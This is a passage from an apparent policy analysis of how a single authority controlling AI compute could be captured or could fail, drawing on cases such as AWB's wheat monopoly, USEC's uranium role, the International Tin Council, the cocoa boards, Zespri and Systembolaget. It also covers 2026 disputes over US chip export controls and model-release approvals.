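Developers sometimes buy compute from a direct competitor. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to a $45 billion deal with SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Jing points out that a supplier can learn when a customer plans to train and how heavily it uses the machines, and could slow the service at a critical moment. A sole operator would have these advantages over every developer, though it would have less reason to abuse them if it sold no models of its own.

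A developer that Nvidia turned away would have little recourse under American law. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2004, the developer would have to show that Nvidia had given up profitable sales for no plausible reason except to harm a competitor. A compute authority bound by the published grounds and reasons suggested for training licences would improve on private discretion, if it kept to them.

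## How such bodies are captured

Even when a licensing law gives clear grounds for refusal, officials still decide which cases to take up, how quickly to act and how to read the evidence. A body is *captured* when those decisions are skewed toward the interests of the people it licenses, sells for or answers to. A compute authority would be at risk of capture by the companies that supply chips and data centres, the largest buyers of compute, and the government in office. Protecting it from one can expose it to another, since the usual way to restrain a powerful company is to give a minister more power.

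### A wheat exporter with a veto over its rivals

From 1939 a government board sold Australia's export wheat. In 1999 the government turned the board into AWB Limited, a company controlled by wheat growers, and one of AWB's subsidiaries kept the export monopoly. AWB listed on the stock exchange in 2001.

The government also set up a regulator, the Wheat Export Authority, which could permit other companies to export. It only had to consult AWB's subsidiary about wheat in bags or containers, but it needed the subsidiary's written approval for bulk shipments, which made up most of the trade. The regulator could not overrule a refusal, so AWB could block any serious competitor.

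The courts couldn't help much either. A grain trader called NEAT applied to export durum wheat in bulk, and AWB's subsidiary withheld the approval it legally needed. NEAT sued, arguing that the subsidiary was applying a fixed policy without considering each application on its merits, but lost in the High Court of Australia in 2003. Three of the five judges held that the subsidiary was a private company entitled to pursue its commercial interests, so a court couldn't review its refusals as it would a government decision.

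AWB's worst abuse involved a customer. While Iraq was under sanctions, it could lawfully sell oil only through a United Nations programme, which held the proceeds and spent them on food, medicine and other supplies. From 1999 AWB helped the Iraqi government to get some of this money in cash:

1. Iraq's grain board told AWB to pay a fee on each tonne of wheat, supposedly for trucking inside Iraq.
2. AWB paid the fee to Alia, a Jordanian company that the Iraqi transport ministry partly owned. Alia did no trucking and passed almost all of the money to the Iraqi government.
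3. AWB added the fee to the price of the wheat in the contracts it submitted to the UN.
4. The UN paid the higher price out of Iraq's oil money, so the fee cost AWB nothing.

In 2005 a UN inquiry under Paul Volcker put AWB's payments at about $222 million, more than any other company's. The Australian government then appointed a retired judge, Terence Cole, to investigate. In November 2006 he reported that the payments totalled about A$290 million and that AWB had concealed their true nature from the UN. He recommended that the authorities consider proceedings against 12 people, 11 of whom had worked for AWB. He found no evidence that Australian ministers had known about the payments.

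In early 2000 the UN passed the Australian government a complaint from Canada, a competitor in the wheat trade, that AWB might be making irregular payments. Australian officials asked AWB about the complaint and accepted its denial. They had no other Australian exporter's contracts with Iraq to compare with AWB's.

AWB's monopoly helps to explain why it could pay so much in bribes for so long. It handled all of Australia's bulk wheat trade, and officials who saw it as the country's wheat seller had little reason to suspect it. The monopoly doesn't explain why AWB paid bribes at all, since Volcker's inquiry found that more than 2,000 companies had made illicit payments to Iraq, and most of them had competitors at home.

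Parliament moved the veto from AWB to the agriculture minister in December 2006, and the minister let some competitors export. A new government abolished the monopoly from July 2008 and let any company that met published standards export in bulk. The police dropped their criminal investigation in 2009. In civil cases, courts fined a few former executives, including the former managing director, who was fined A$100,000.

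An authority could accidentally give Nvidia or Microsoft a veto over competitors' licences, even though no AI proposal would grant one formally. If it had too few engineers, it might ask the established companies whether a newcomer's chips or data centres were secure enough, and then treat their objections as decisive. Those companies would probably know the technology best, but would also profit from a refusal.

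### An agent that lost money by doing its job

AWB used its position for its own benefit. The United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) had a more awkward problem, because its public duty conflicted with its business interests even when everyone obeyed the law.

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. Over 20 years, Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. The deal was expected to be worth about $12 billion. It gave Russia money it badly needed and kept the uranium from thieves.

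USEC was the sole American agent for these purchases. It also ran the country's two uranium enrichment plants and sold their output to the same power companies. Every delivery from Russia therefore replaced fuel that USEC could have enriched itself.

The industry measures enrichment in *separative work units*, and at full speed the Russian deal supplied about 5.5 million of them a year. Suppose, for illustration, that USEC paid Russia $90 a unit and could produce one more unit in its own plants for $70. USEC would then pay $20 more for each Russian unit than for making its own, or $110 million more a year. Delaying the deal by a year would save USEC that amount but leave about 30 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium in Russia for another year.

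The government could accept that loss for the sake of security while it owned USEC. In July 1998 it sold the company to private investors for about $1.9 billion. USEC remained the agent, but its managers now had shareholders to satisfy.

The economist Joseph Stiglitz had argued against the sale inside the Clinton administration. He later wrote in *Globalization and Its Discontents* that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of much larger deliveries and had paid to keep the offer secret. Stiglitz lost that argument, so his account needs some caution, but USEC's public behaviour after the sale fits the incentive he described. Market prices had fallen below what USEC had agreed to pay Russia, and in 1999 it asked the government for about $200 million to cover its losses, while suggesting that it might give up its role as agent. The government refused, and USEC stayed on as agent.

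USEC did not cause every interruption. It paid Russia only for the enrichment, so Russia had to sell the natural uranium contained in the fuel separately. Russia struggled to find buyers and suspended deliveries in 1998. The American government had made the uranium harder to sell by giving USEC large stocks of its own before selling the company, which helped depress the price. Congress ended the dispute by spending $325 million on the Russian uranium.

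The programme still finished on time. USEC and Russia agreed in 2002 to link the price to the market, which removed much of the reason to delay, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy the following March. The government could have appointed another agent, which probably weakened USEC's threat to leave. The deal survived the conflict of interest, but the conflict cost public money and caused several years of avoidable arguments. If Stiglitz is right, the uranium could also have left Russia sooner.

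The closest parallel for compute would be a sole operator that rented out its own machines and also decided whether anyone else could build a large cluster. Each approval would create a competitor for the operator. Structural separation, the remedy suggested for cloud companies, would give the two jobs to different organisations.

### Rules that suit the largest buyers

A regulator can also favour some customers without refusing anyone, by writing conditions that only those customers can easily meet. The clearest accusation of this kind in AI concerns the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) call "effectively regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google" in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*.

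Patel and colleagues base their argument on the geographic limits for universal validated end users. These companies had to keep at least 75% of their computing power in the United States and the other top-group countries, and no more than 7% in any single middle-group country. American companies also had to keep half of their total in the United States. According to Patel and colleagues, the big American cloud companies already met these limits comfortably and would continue to for years.

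The 7% limit was generous to large companies. One with two million H100-equivalents worldwide could have put 140,000 of them in Malaysia, while companies without special status would have had to share the national cap of about 50,000. A Malaysian competitor could apply for national status, but it had to meet 19 certification and policy requirements, by Patel and colleagues' count, and get approval from four government departments. Patel and colleagues expected the rule to shift chips toward the American companies without greatly reducing the total.

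This is good evidence of who would have gained from the rule, but it doesn't show that they shaped it. Officials who feared smuggling had their own reasons to prefer large American companies, which have more to lose from breaking the law and are easier to inspect. Microsoft also asked the new administration in February 2025 to remove the caps on middle-group countries, which would be odd if it had shaped the rule for its own benefit.

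One way to tell capture from caution is to ask whether a newcomer with equally good security could qualify. The limits on where a company kept its chips fail that test, because a Malaysian company with all its data centres at home could never meet them, however good its security. The November 2026 rule also fails, because it exempts companies from the country licence if their parent companies are American.

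### Megaspeed and the Commerce Department

Most of the 2026 evidence concerns the licensing office itself. American officials suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips, was helping to divert chips to China. Other departments wanted the Commerce Department to put it on the *Entity List*. Companies on this list need a licence to receive American goods, and the government usually refuses to grant one.

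Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which quotes the official documents, reports that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and American agents inspected a site with the Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal part of the investigation.

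Commerce listed Megaspeed and six related or allegedly similar companies only on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and didn't claim that any had occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that inspections by Commerce, the Malaysian government and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. None of the three had publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*.

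Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. On 13 November he said on television that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months. He added, "But Commerce has the pen" (The Straits Times, *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*).

Under the rules, Commerce shouldn't have been able to hold up the listing alone. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides on additions. The Trade Representative has no vote. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), a majority can add a company, while removing one takes a unanimous vote. If Bessent's account is right, State, Defense and the Treasury would have had a majority, with three of five votes. Without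 the Treasury, State and Defense had only two of four and would also have needed Energy.

The regulations require the committee to vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal. The chair comes from Commerce, so the department can delay a vote by withholding a proposal. This may be what Bessent meant by "the pen", although the public record doesn't show whether anyone made a formal proposal. A compute authority with several departments on its board would need to let any member put a case to a vote.

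The reason for Commerce's delay is much less certain. Axios, as relayed by IBTimes UK, reported, citing unnamed sources, that White House and intelligence officials had been pressing Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025. He allegedly resisted because the listing might worsen trade tensions with China. His undersecretary for export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, reportedly told other officials that the decision was Lutnick's.

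| Claim | What supports or contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Commerce investigated Megaspeed from 2024 | Joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments |
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Under investigation; Megaspeed denies it |
| Four agencies favoured a listing for months | Bessent said so on the record |
| Lutnick resisted for the sake of trade with China | Unnamed sources |
| Bessent confronted Lutnick about it on 5 November | Unnamed sources; Commerce says the conversation never happened |
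| Nvidia influenced Commerce's decision | House Democrats are investigating |

If the reported motive is correct, the case looks more like a government putting diplomacy ahead of enforcement than a seller controlling its regulator. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* also notes that Commerce had added no companies to the Entity List since October 2025. Such a general freeze would have protected Megaspeed without anyone doing Nvidia a favour.

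Ordinary slowness could also explain some of the delay, but it is a weak explanation for a case that cabinet members were reportedly raising in person. In August 2025 officials described the worst backlog of export licences in more than 30 years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up in U.S. Commerce Department's worst export*, and important posts were vacant. In 2023 the bureau had answered licence applications in 38 days on average. Yet once the scandal had broken, Commerce listed Megaspeed within ten days of Bessent's complaint.

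It is also unclear how much harm the delay did. Nvidia had already stopped its own sales, so the listing mattered mainly for resellers and other American suppliers. Nobody has published a count of the chips Megaspeed received after June 2025.

### Nvidia and the White House

Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia and ran it for three decades, resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, after the press reported his relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. The Associated Press's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026) adds that he had lobbied Washington to loosen the limits on chip sales to China. The relationship alone does not show how Commerce made its decisions, and Jensen Huang has testified that Alice Huang never lobbied him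 on export controls.

Huang's reinstatement bears more directly on the licensing office. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, days after ruling this out. President Trump had called for his return and assured the board that it posed no risk to national security. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) quotes Trump as saying afterwards, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." Nvidia's directors said they had satisfied themselves of Huang's candour, and Huang has denied that the president pressured them.

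When a president takes sides over who runs the main chip seller, the officials who regulate it have a harder job. They were still investigating one of Nvidia's customers when their superior announced that Nvidia's chief executive was no danger. Trump also reportedly owns Nvidia shares, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*, and the government takes a quarter of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Even an honest official could worry about the consequences of an unwelcome finding.

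Congress has also asked about Nvidia's $25 million donation toward the president's new White House ballroom. A month after the donation, the administration decided to let Nvidia sell H200s to China. Huang testified that the two were unrelated, according to KPBS's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). He also said that the White House had asked for the donation, as Representative Brian Mast recounted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). The timing does not prove that the donation influenced the licence. But a company would find it hard to refuse a request from a government that controls its exports, so the government may pressure the seller as easily as the reverse.

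Investigators may never settle this, partly because Huang regularly deleted his messages, including those with the president. Lutnick was due to give his own account to Congress on 17 December, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening inquiry as livid lawmakers demand answers*. A licensing law could require officials and applicants to keep records of their contacts, and forbid applicants to fund officials' projects while a decision is pending.

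### A gate without published rules

The Commerce Department has published the grounds and voting rules for the Entity List, but when the Trump administration began to control the release of new AI models in 2026, it published almost no rules. These controls apply to finished models rather than compute, but they give some idea of how an American government might use wide discretion over frontier developers.

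The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how the system developed. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June the president signed an executive order on frontier models, but the order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to a second Anthropic model, Fable, forcing Anthropic to withdraw both from public use.

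At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait those 12 days, but it had just seen what could happen to a competitor.

The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for such releases in August and kept it secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that outsiders couldn't determine, including which models it covers and who has access to the framework. Adam Conner also wrote the earlier article, so the two are not independent assessments, and the Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes this administration.

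The center's main worry is favouritism. Officials could decide that one political party was a "trusted partner" and give it early access to a model before an election, or hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's. The article offers no evidence that either has happened. It does note that Anthropic, the company that received the harshest treatment, had already been fighting the Defense Department in court since February.

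The restrictions on Anthropic could have been retaliation, a sensible response to a dangerous model, or both. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell which, and even an honest government can't show that its decision was fair.

### Speed in an emergency

Officials have a serious reason to want discretion, because dangerous technology may develop faster than they can make rules. At the speed assumed in the licensing example, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. If an authority had to consult the public for 60 days before it could stop such a cluster, the developer would complete more than twice that much training in the meantime. Published criteria can also go out of date, as Ball's example of reasoning models suggests.

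Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to act against a model, and that another administration might have restricted Mythos too. American export law already lets the Bureau of Industry and Security add a company to the Entity List without advance notice or public comment.

Megaspeed weakens the case for that power. Commerce could have listed it without consultation as soon as the committee voted, but took until November 2026. An authority that can act quickly can also choose not to act, and outsiders are much less likely to notice inaction. An emergency power would be more convincing if a formal warning from another agency required the authority to act or record its reasons for not acting within a few weeks.

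The power to stop a run can also be separated from the power to keep it stopped. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Similarly, a compute authority could halt a suspicious run at once, but it would have to tell the developer why within days and get the agreement of a court or an independent panel to continue the halt. Some of the evidence might legitimately have to stay secret, but the authority would rarely need to hide the order's existence, the company it applied to or its expiry date.

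## Why some single-channel bodies collapse and others last

AWB lost its wheat monopoly within two years of the Cole report, while USEC remained the uranium agent through fifteen years of complaints. A scandal or conflict of interest is therefore a poor predictor of how long a single-channel body will last. Economists have better evidence on cartels, which are similar arrangements in which competing producers agree to fix prices or limit output.

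### How long cartels last

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares studies covering many industries and more than a century. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years, depending on the sample. Many broke up within a year, and a few survived for decades. The paper counts 50 separate periods of cooperation in 19 industries that historians have studied closely. Their median length was six years, but a few very long-lived cartels, such as De Beers's, raised the average to 14.

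In one sample of 50 cartel periods, secret cheating by members ended only three, although economists long assumed it was why cartels fail. New competitors ended just over a third, and quarrels over how to divide the market ended about a quarter. Wars and legal action ended another quarter. Studies of other samples attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to internal trouble, but they count open disagreements together with cheating.

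A new competitor can quickly end a cartel. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993 (Levenstein and Suslow 2010, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*). The cartel's members abandoned their agreement the following year.

That study covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities caught after 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. About a third had a plan for members whose sales differed from their quotas. In the citric acid cartel, for example, a company that sold too much one year had to buy from one that had sold too little. Cartels with such plans were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. The study concludes, "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be a symptom of trouble as much as a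 cause, since cartels whose members get along have no reason to retaliate.

Letting members leave may also do less damage than it seems. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that cartels with more companies joining and leaving were less likely to break down. The companies that came and went were mostly small members of large cartels, so their departures may not have mattered much.

The evidence on interest rates is mixed. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow found that, among more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, breakups were more common when real interest rates were high. High rates reduce the value of future profits relative to a quick gain today. Among the 81 international cartels, market interest rates had no clear effect, but a cartel was more likely to break up when a member was close to bankruptcy.

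All these samples are biased toward cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, and the rest may have been quite different. Antitrust action ended almost 80% of the 81 international cartels, so nobody knows how long those cartels would have lasted otherwise. The 2006 survey leaves out state-run cartels because governments want more than profit and have other ways to enforce their rules.

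The cartel evidence fits an international compute authority better than a national one, because an international authority would depend on governments that could refuse to join, argue about their shares or leave. A national authority would have legal power over developers and wouldn't need their consent.

### How the Tin Council went bankrupt

The International Tin Council was an organisation of this kind. Governments of tin-producing and tin-consuming countries set it up under a treaty that took effect in 1956, and renewed the treaty five times. It was never the sole seller of tin, but it controlled its members' exports and tried to hold the world price within a band:

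1. The members agreed on a floor and a ceiling price.
2. If the price fell toward the floor, the manager of the Council's *buffer stock* bought tin and stored it. If the price rose toward the ceiling, the manager sold.
3. If buying wasn't enough, the producing members cut their exports.
4. The members paid for the first purchases. For more, the Council could borrow, with its tin as security.

*Conduct Unbecoming* (Mallory, 1990) traces what went wrong at the International Tin Council. The 1982 treaty had 22 members, but Bolivia, Brazil and the United States were not among them. In 1981 the Council had raised its price band even though consumption had dropped to 85% of production. Its producing members then cut their exports by almost 40%, and outsiders took their customers. Brazil increased its exports by more than half in 1984, to over a tenth of the world total, and smugglers in Southeast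 Asia supplied about the same amount.

The Council also set its price floor in Malaysian ringgit, which followed the US dollar, but borrowed and traded mostly in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor went from about £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to over £10,000 in early 1985, although tin was no scarcer. Then the pound recovered, and the tin that the Council had pledged to its lenders lost value in pounds. The lenders asked for more security, but the Council had already run out of cash.

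A lower floor price might have saved the Council. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the producers' votes and two-thirds of the consumers', and Malaysia alone could block a cut. In March 1985 the members let the manager trade below the floor but didn't lower it. In May the chairman warned them that the Council could become insolvent. Even members lacked important facts, and outsiders knew much less. In UK Parliament's *Tin Industry*, a British minister complains that the Council's rules restricted what members could find out, and that they didn't know the manager had been selling large amounts of tin forward without fixing a price.

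On 24 October 1985 the manager telephoned the London Metal Exchange to say that the money had run out. The auditors put the Council's gross liabilities at £897 million, about a third owed to banks and the rest to metal brokers. That was more than six times the members' initial contributions, which had been equivalent to 19,666 tonnes of tin at £7,084 a tonne, or about £139 million (UK Parliament, 1985).

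It also had about 120,800 tonnes of tin to sell, enough for eight months of world consumption. At £6,250 a tonne, the price the exchange later imposed to settle its members' contracts, that tin would have fetched about £755 million, leaving a gap of £142 million. The price soon fell below £4,000, which widened the gap to more than £410 million. These figures are rough because creditors already held some of the tin as security, but they show how much a borrower can lose when its own purchases have been holding up the price of its collateral.

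The creditors proposed a new company that would take over the tin and sell it slowly over three years. Governments would have put in £200 million, brokers £50 million and banks £20 million. Most members supported the plan conditionally, but Indonesia and Thailand vetoed it in March 1986. Indonesia objected to paying £15 million. That year Malaysia closed 30% of its mines and Thailand closed 40%, and the two countries together lost 13,500 mining jobs.

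### Who owed the money

The treaty set out how members would divide any assets left over when it ended, but not who would pay the Council's debts to outsiders. The banks and brokers sued the member states in London, arguing that the Council had no legal existence apart from its members, that the members shared its debts even if it did, and that it had borrowed as their agent.

The Court of Appeal rejected all three in 1988, although one of its three judges thought the members should pay. The court called the Council's behaviour "unbecoming to an international organization" and said that its members had at least a moral duty to fund it. The House of Lords dismissed the final appeal on 26 October 1989 in *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). The states settled anyway in December, for what Mallory calls a fraction of the claims. Later accounts put the settlement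 at £182.5 million.

*The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that commodity agreements need realistic prices and control over a high share of production. The International Tin Council had neither by 1985. Its borrowing turned a slow failure into a sudden one, because when the money ran out, it could not stop buying without imposing losses on its lenders, as it could have if it had spent only its own money.

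A compute authority that bought chips with loans would take a similar risk. Suppose it borrowed $3 billion for 100,000 chips and their resale value fell by 30% a year. After two years they would be worth $1.47 billion, less than half the loan. Chips don't lose value every year, as the rise in H100 rents in 2026 shows, but lenders would want to know whether the governments behind the authority had promised to repay them. The founding treaty should specify this before anybody lends. A permit office with no chips and no debts would avoid the problem.

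### Why governments taxed cocoa farmers

Comparing Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana is close to a natural experiment. All three are in West Africa and sell cocoa on the same world market, and each gave a state body control over exports around the mid-twentieth century. Nigeria abolished its board, Côte d'Ivoire dismantled its system and later rebuilt it, and Ghana kept its board.

The boards were supposed to protect farmers from unstable prices by saving money in good years and spending it in bad ones, but governments often kept much of the difference between the world price and what farmers received. The political scientist Robert Bates explained why in *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981). New governments wanted money for industry and cheap food for the cities, and they could easily collect the money through a board that handled every export. City workers could strike or riot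 outside the president's office, but farmers were numerous, poor and scattered, so organising a protest took more effort from each of them than the expected gain was worth.

Bates also explained why governments didn't win farmers' support by paying them more. A higher price benefits every farmer, including those who vote for the opposition. A government that keeps the price low can spend the money it saves on fertiliser, loans and jobs for its supporters and withhold these from everyone else, so a policy that harmed the country's farms could still benefit its rulers.

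If the argument is right, farmers with political power should be treated better. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the first president of Côte d'Ivoire, was a wealthy cocoa planter who had led a planters' union, and he generally treated cocoa farmers better than Ghana's rulers did. Ghana's output fell from over 550,000 tonnes in 1964–65 to about 160,000 in 1983–84. Drought and fires contributed to the later decline, but farmers had been neglecting their trees or smuggling beans to neighbouring countries for years. Côte d'Ivoire overtook Ghana as the largest producer in the late 1970s.

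In compute, the largest developers are few, rich and well organised, much like the city interests in Bates's account, while universities and small companies are closer to the farmers. An authority that charged high fees and then gave discounts at its discretion could gain the same kind of hold over these smaller users.

### Three cocoa boards, three outcomes

Nigeria abolished its cocoa board in 1986 as part of an economic reform programme. Farmers' prices rose sharply, although much of the increase came from a large devaluation of the currency. Inexperienced traders rushed into the market and exported badly dried beans, and some paid more than the cocoa was worth to get money out of the country. The trade stabilised after a few years, and output roughly doubled over the next two decades. Nigerian farmers lost the guaranteed price but no longer paid the board's taxes.

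The Ivorian cocoa body, usually called Caistab, licensed private exporters and never handled most of the beans itself. It set the price at each step of the trade, paid exporters the difference when the world price was too low, and collected the surplus when it was high. When world prices fell in the late 1980s, President Houphouët-Boigny kept cocoa off the market to force them up. Other countries kept selling, and in 1989 he gave up and halved the price farmers received. His successors closed Caistab in 1999 under pressure from the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund.

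After the old body was abolished, several smaller agencies took over its work, and large sums from the levies on cocoa disappeared. The government arrested many of the agencies' leaders in 2008. It still wanted to control the country's most important export, and from 2012 a new central body, the Conseil du Café-Cacao, sold most of each crop in advance and used the proceeds to guarantee farmers a price.

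Ghana reformed its cocoa board, now called Cocobod, instead of closing it. It cut the board's staff from about 100,000 in the early 1980s to around 5,000 twenty years later, and let private companies buy beans from farmers on the board's behalf. Cocobod raised farmers' share of the price and kept its reputation for quality. From the early 1990s it borrowed from international banks each year to pay for the crop, with export contracts as security. In 2010–11 Ghana produced a million tonnes of cocoa.

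The same financing later got Cocobod into serious trouble. It had sold much of the 2023–24 crop in advance, but disease, bad weather, smuggling and illegal gold mining reduced the harvest. Cocobod had to carry over contracts for about a third of a million tonnes, many of them at around $2,600 a tonne, while the world price climbed above $10,000. Delivering 300,000 tonnes at $2,600 when the market price is $7,000 means giving up $1.32 billion. Banks became reluctant to lend, and Cocobod went without its usual international loan for the 2024–25 season. In 2025 the government put its debts at more than 32 billion cedis, roughly $2 billion at the time.

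Then prices fell. In October 2025 Cocobod set the farmers' price at 58,000 cedis a tonne, which soon made Ghana's beans too expensive for foreign buyers. Beans piled up and farmers waited months to be paid. In February 2026 the government cut the price by almost 29%, to 41,392 cedis, and announced plans to convert some of Cocobod's debt into equity and to pay farmers at least a set share of the export price. Cocobod lost money both when cocoa prices rose and when they fell, because each time it had committed to a price before it knew how the market would move.

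Comparing the three countries weakens the idea that a board lasts because it serves its producers. Ghana's board survived the years when it treated farmers worst, probably because the government needed the revenue. The comparison doesn't clearly show which country's system worked best, because Nigeria had an oil boom that drew workers off the farms, Côte d'Ivoire had two civil wars, and all three changed their currency policies at different times.

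### Kiwifruit growers who own their exporter

New Zealand's kiwifruit growers asked for a single export desk after rival exporters undercut one another in the 1980s. Zespri, a company owned by current and former growers, has filled that role since 2000. Regulations made under a 1999 law give it the right to export kiwifruit to every country except Australia. Growers can also sell within New Zealand without going through Zespri.

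A separate regulator, Kiwifruit New Zealand, enforces limits on how Zespri uses this power. Zespri must not discriminate unfairly among suppliers, must disclose information about its performance, and faces restrictions on entering other businesses. The regulator can also let other exporters sell kiwifruit in partnership with Zespri. In Australia, by contrast, AWB's subsidiary could veto its competitors.

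Zespri's owners have reason to keep it because a grower is paid for the fruit and, as a shareholder, may also receive a dividend. In a 2015 industry vote, more than 90% of voters supported the single desk. The interests of growers and shareholders don't match perfectly, because some growers own many shares and others own none, and shareholders do better if Zespri charges more for its services. But growers can see what they are paid and vote against changes they dislike, which Ghana's farmers couldn't do.

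Outside supply has still been a serious problem. Zespri owns the plant variety rights to its most profitable fruit, the yellow SunGold, and growers pay large sums for licences to plant it. Someone took cuttings to China, where Zespri estimated that farmers had planted more than 5,000 hectares by 2021. In 2020 a New Zealand court ordered a grower who had sold the variety in China to pay Zespri nearly NZ$15 million, but it couldn't have the vines removed. Zespri proposed a trial in which it would buy and sell some of the Chinese fruit, as De Beers did on a larger scale with Angolan diamonds.

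Zespri survives unlicensed growing because it doesn't need to control every kiwifruit. It earns a premium from its brand and quality, and unlicensed fruit reduces that premium without ending it. Stolen model weights would resemble kiwifruit cuttings, since one copy is enough to make many more. But an authority that exists to prevent dangerous AI couldn't treat stolen weights as ordinary competition.

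### Sweden's alcohol shops

Systembolaget is the only company that may run shops selling wine, spirits and beer stronger than 3.5% to the Swedish public. The state set it up in 1955 by merging local companies, some of which grew out of nineteenth-century schemes to take private profit out of selling alcohol. Its purpose is to limit the harm from drinking. It doesn't advertise discounts, it closes on Sundays, and its profits go to the state.

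Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, which threatened the monopoly because EU law requires goods to move freely between member countries. Sweden gave up its state monopolies on importing, exporting and wholesaling alcohol but kept the one on retail sales. Harry Franzén, a shopkeeper, deliberately sold wine without a licence and argued that the law he had broken was invalid. A Swedish court asked the European Court of Justice for a ruling, which came in October 1997.

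European law lets a state keep a sales monopoly if it doesn't put goods from other member states at a disadvantage. The court applied this test to the way Systembolaget actually worked:

1. *Choosing products.* It had to use criteria that didn't depend on where a drink came from, and suppliers could take a refusal to an independent board.
2. *Running shops.* The limited number of shops must not make imported drinks harder to get than Swedish ones.
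3. *Promoting products.* The same rules had to apply to drinks from every country.

The court upheld Systembolaget's monopoly but struck down Sweden's separate licensing rules for importers, because the fees and storage requirements made importing more expensive and Sweden hadn't shown that public health required them. The court judged each rule on whether it treated foreign sellers fairly, so the licensing rules failed even though they looked less restrictive than the monopoly.

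Systembolaget has no private owners, but in the early 2000s prosecutors still charged dozens of its shop managers with taking bribes from suppliers who wanted better sales. The monopoly also has many gaps. Swedes bring alcohol home from Denmark and Germany and order it from foreign websites, and since June 2025 small producers have been able to sell limited amounts to visitors on their premises. People who dislike the monopoly can usually get around it, which probably makes them less determined to abolish it.

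### The bodies side by side

| Body | Legal basis | Owner | Who could leave | Separate regulator | Outside supply | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Beers's selling arm | Private contracts | Private shareholders | Producers, when contracts ended | No | A fifth, later more than half | Gave up managing the market in 2000 |
| Canadian Wheat Board | National law | No shareholders; farmers elected most directors from 1998 | Prairie farmers only through feed sales or the buyback | No | Other countries' wheat | Lost its single desk in 2012 |
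| AWB | National law | Shareholders, under growers' control | Growers only at home or in small shipments | Yes, but AWB had a veto | Other countries' wheat | Lost its monopoly in 2008 |
| USEC | Government appointment | The state, then private investors | USEC could resign | No, but the government could replace it | Other enrichment companies | Finished the Russian deal in 2013, bankrupt in 2014 |
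| International Tin Council | Treaty | Member states | States, at each renewal | No | Brazil, smugglers, the US stockpile | Defaulted in 1985 |
| Nigeria's cocoa board | National law | The state | Farmers only by smuggling | No | Smuggling, other countries' cocoa | Abolished in 1986 |
| Caistab and its successor | National law | The state | Farmers only by smuggling | No | Smuggling, other countries' cocoa | Closed in 1999, replaced from 2012 |
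| Ghana's Cocobod | National law | The state | Farmers only by smuggling | No | Smuggling, other countries' cocoa | Operating with heavy debts |
| Zespri | National law | Current and former growers | Growers, to sell at home or in Australia | Yes | Foreign fruit, unlicensed vines in China | Operating |
| Systembolaget | National law, tested in an EU court | The state | Buyers, by shopping abroad | Courts and an appeals board | Travellers, foreign websites | Operating |
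| Intelsat | Treaty | Members, by use | Member states | No | Regional satellites, then cables | Became private in 2001 |
| India's opium agency | National law and a treaty | The state | Farmers, by growing something else | An international board monitors it | Perhaps 200–300 tons diverted a year | Operating |
| Mississippi cannabis farm | Federal contract | Public university | Researchers had no other legal source | The DEA | Illegal and state-licensed growers | Lost its monopoly in 2021 |

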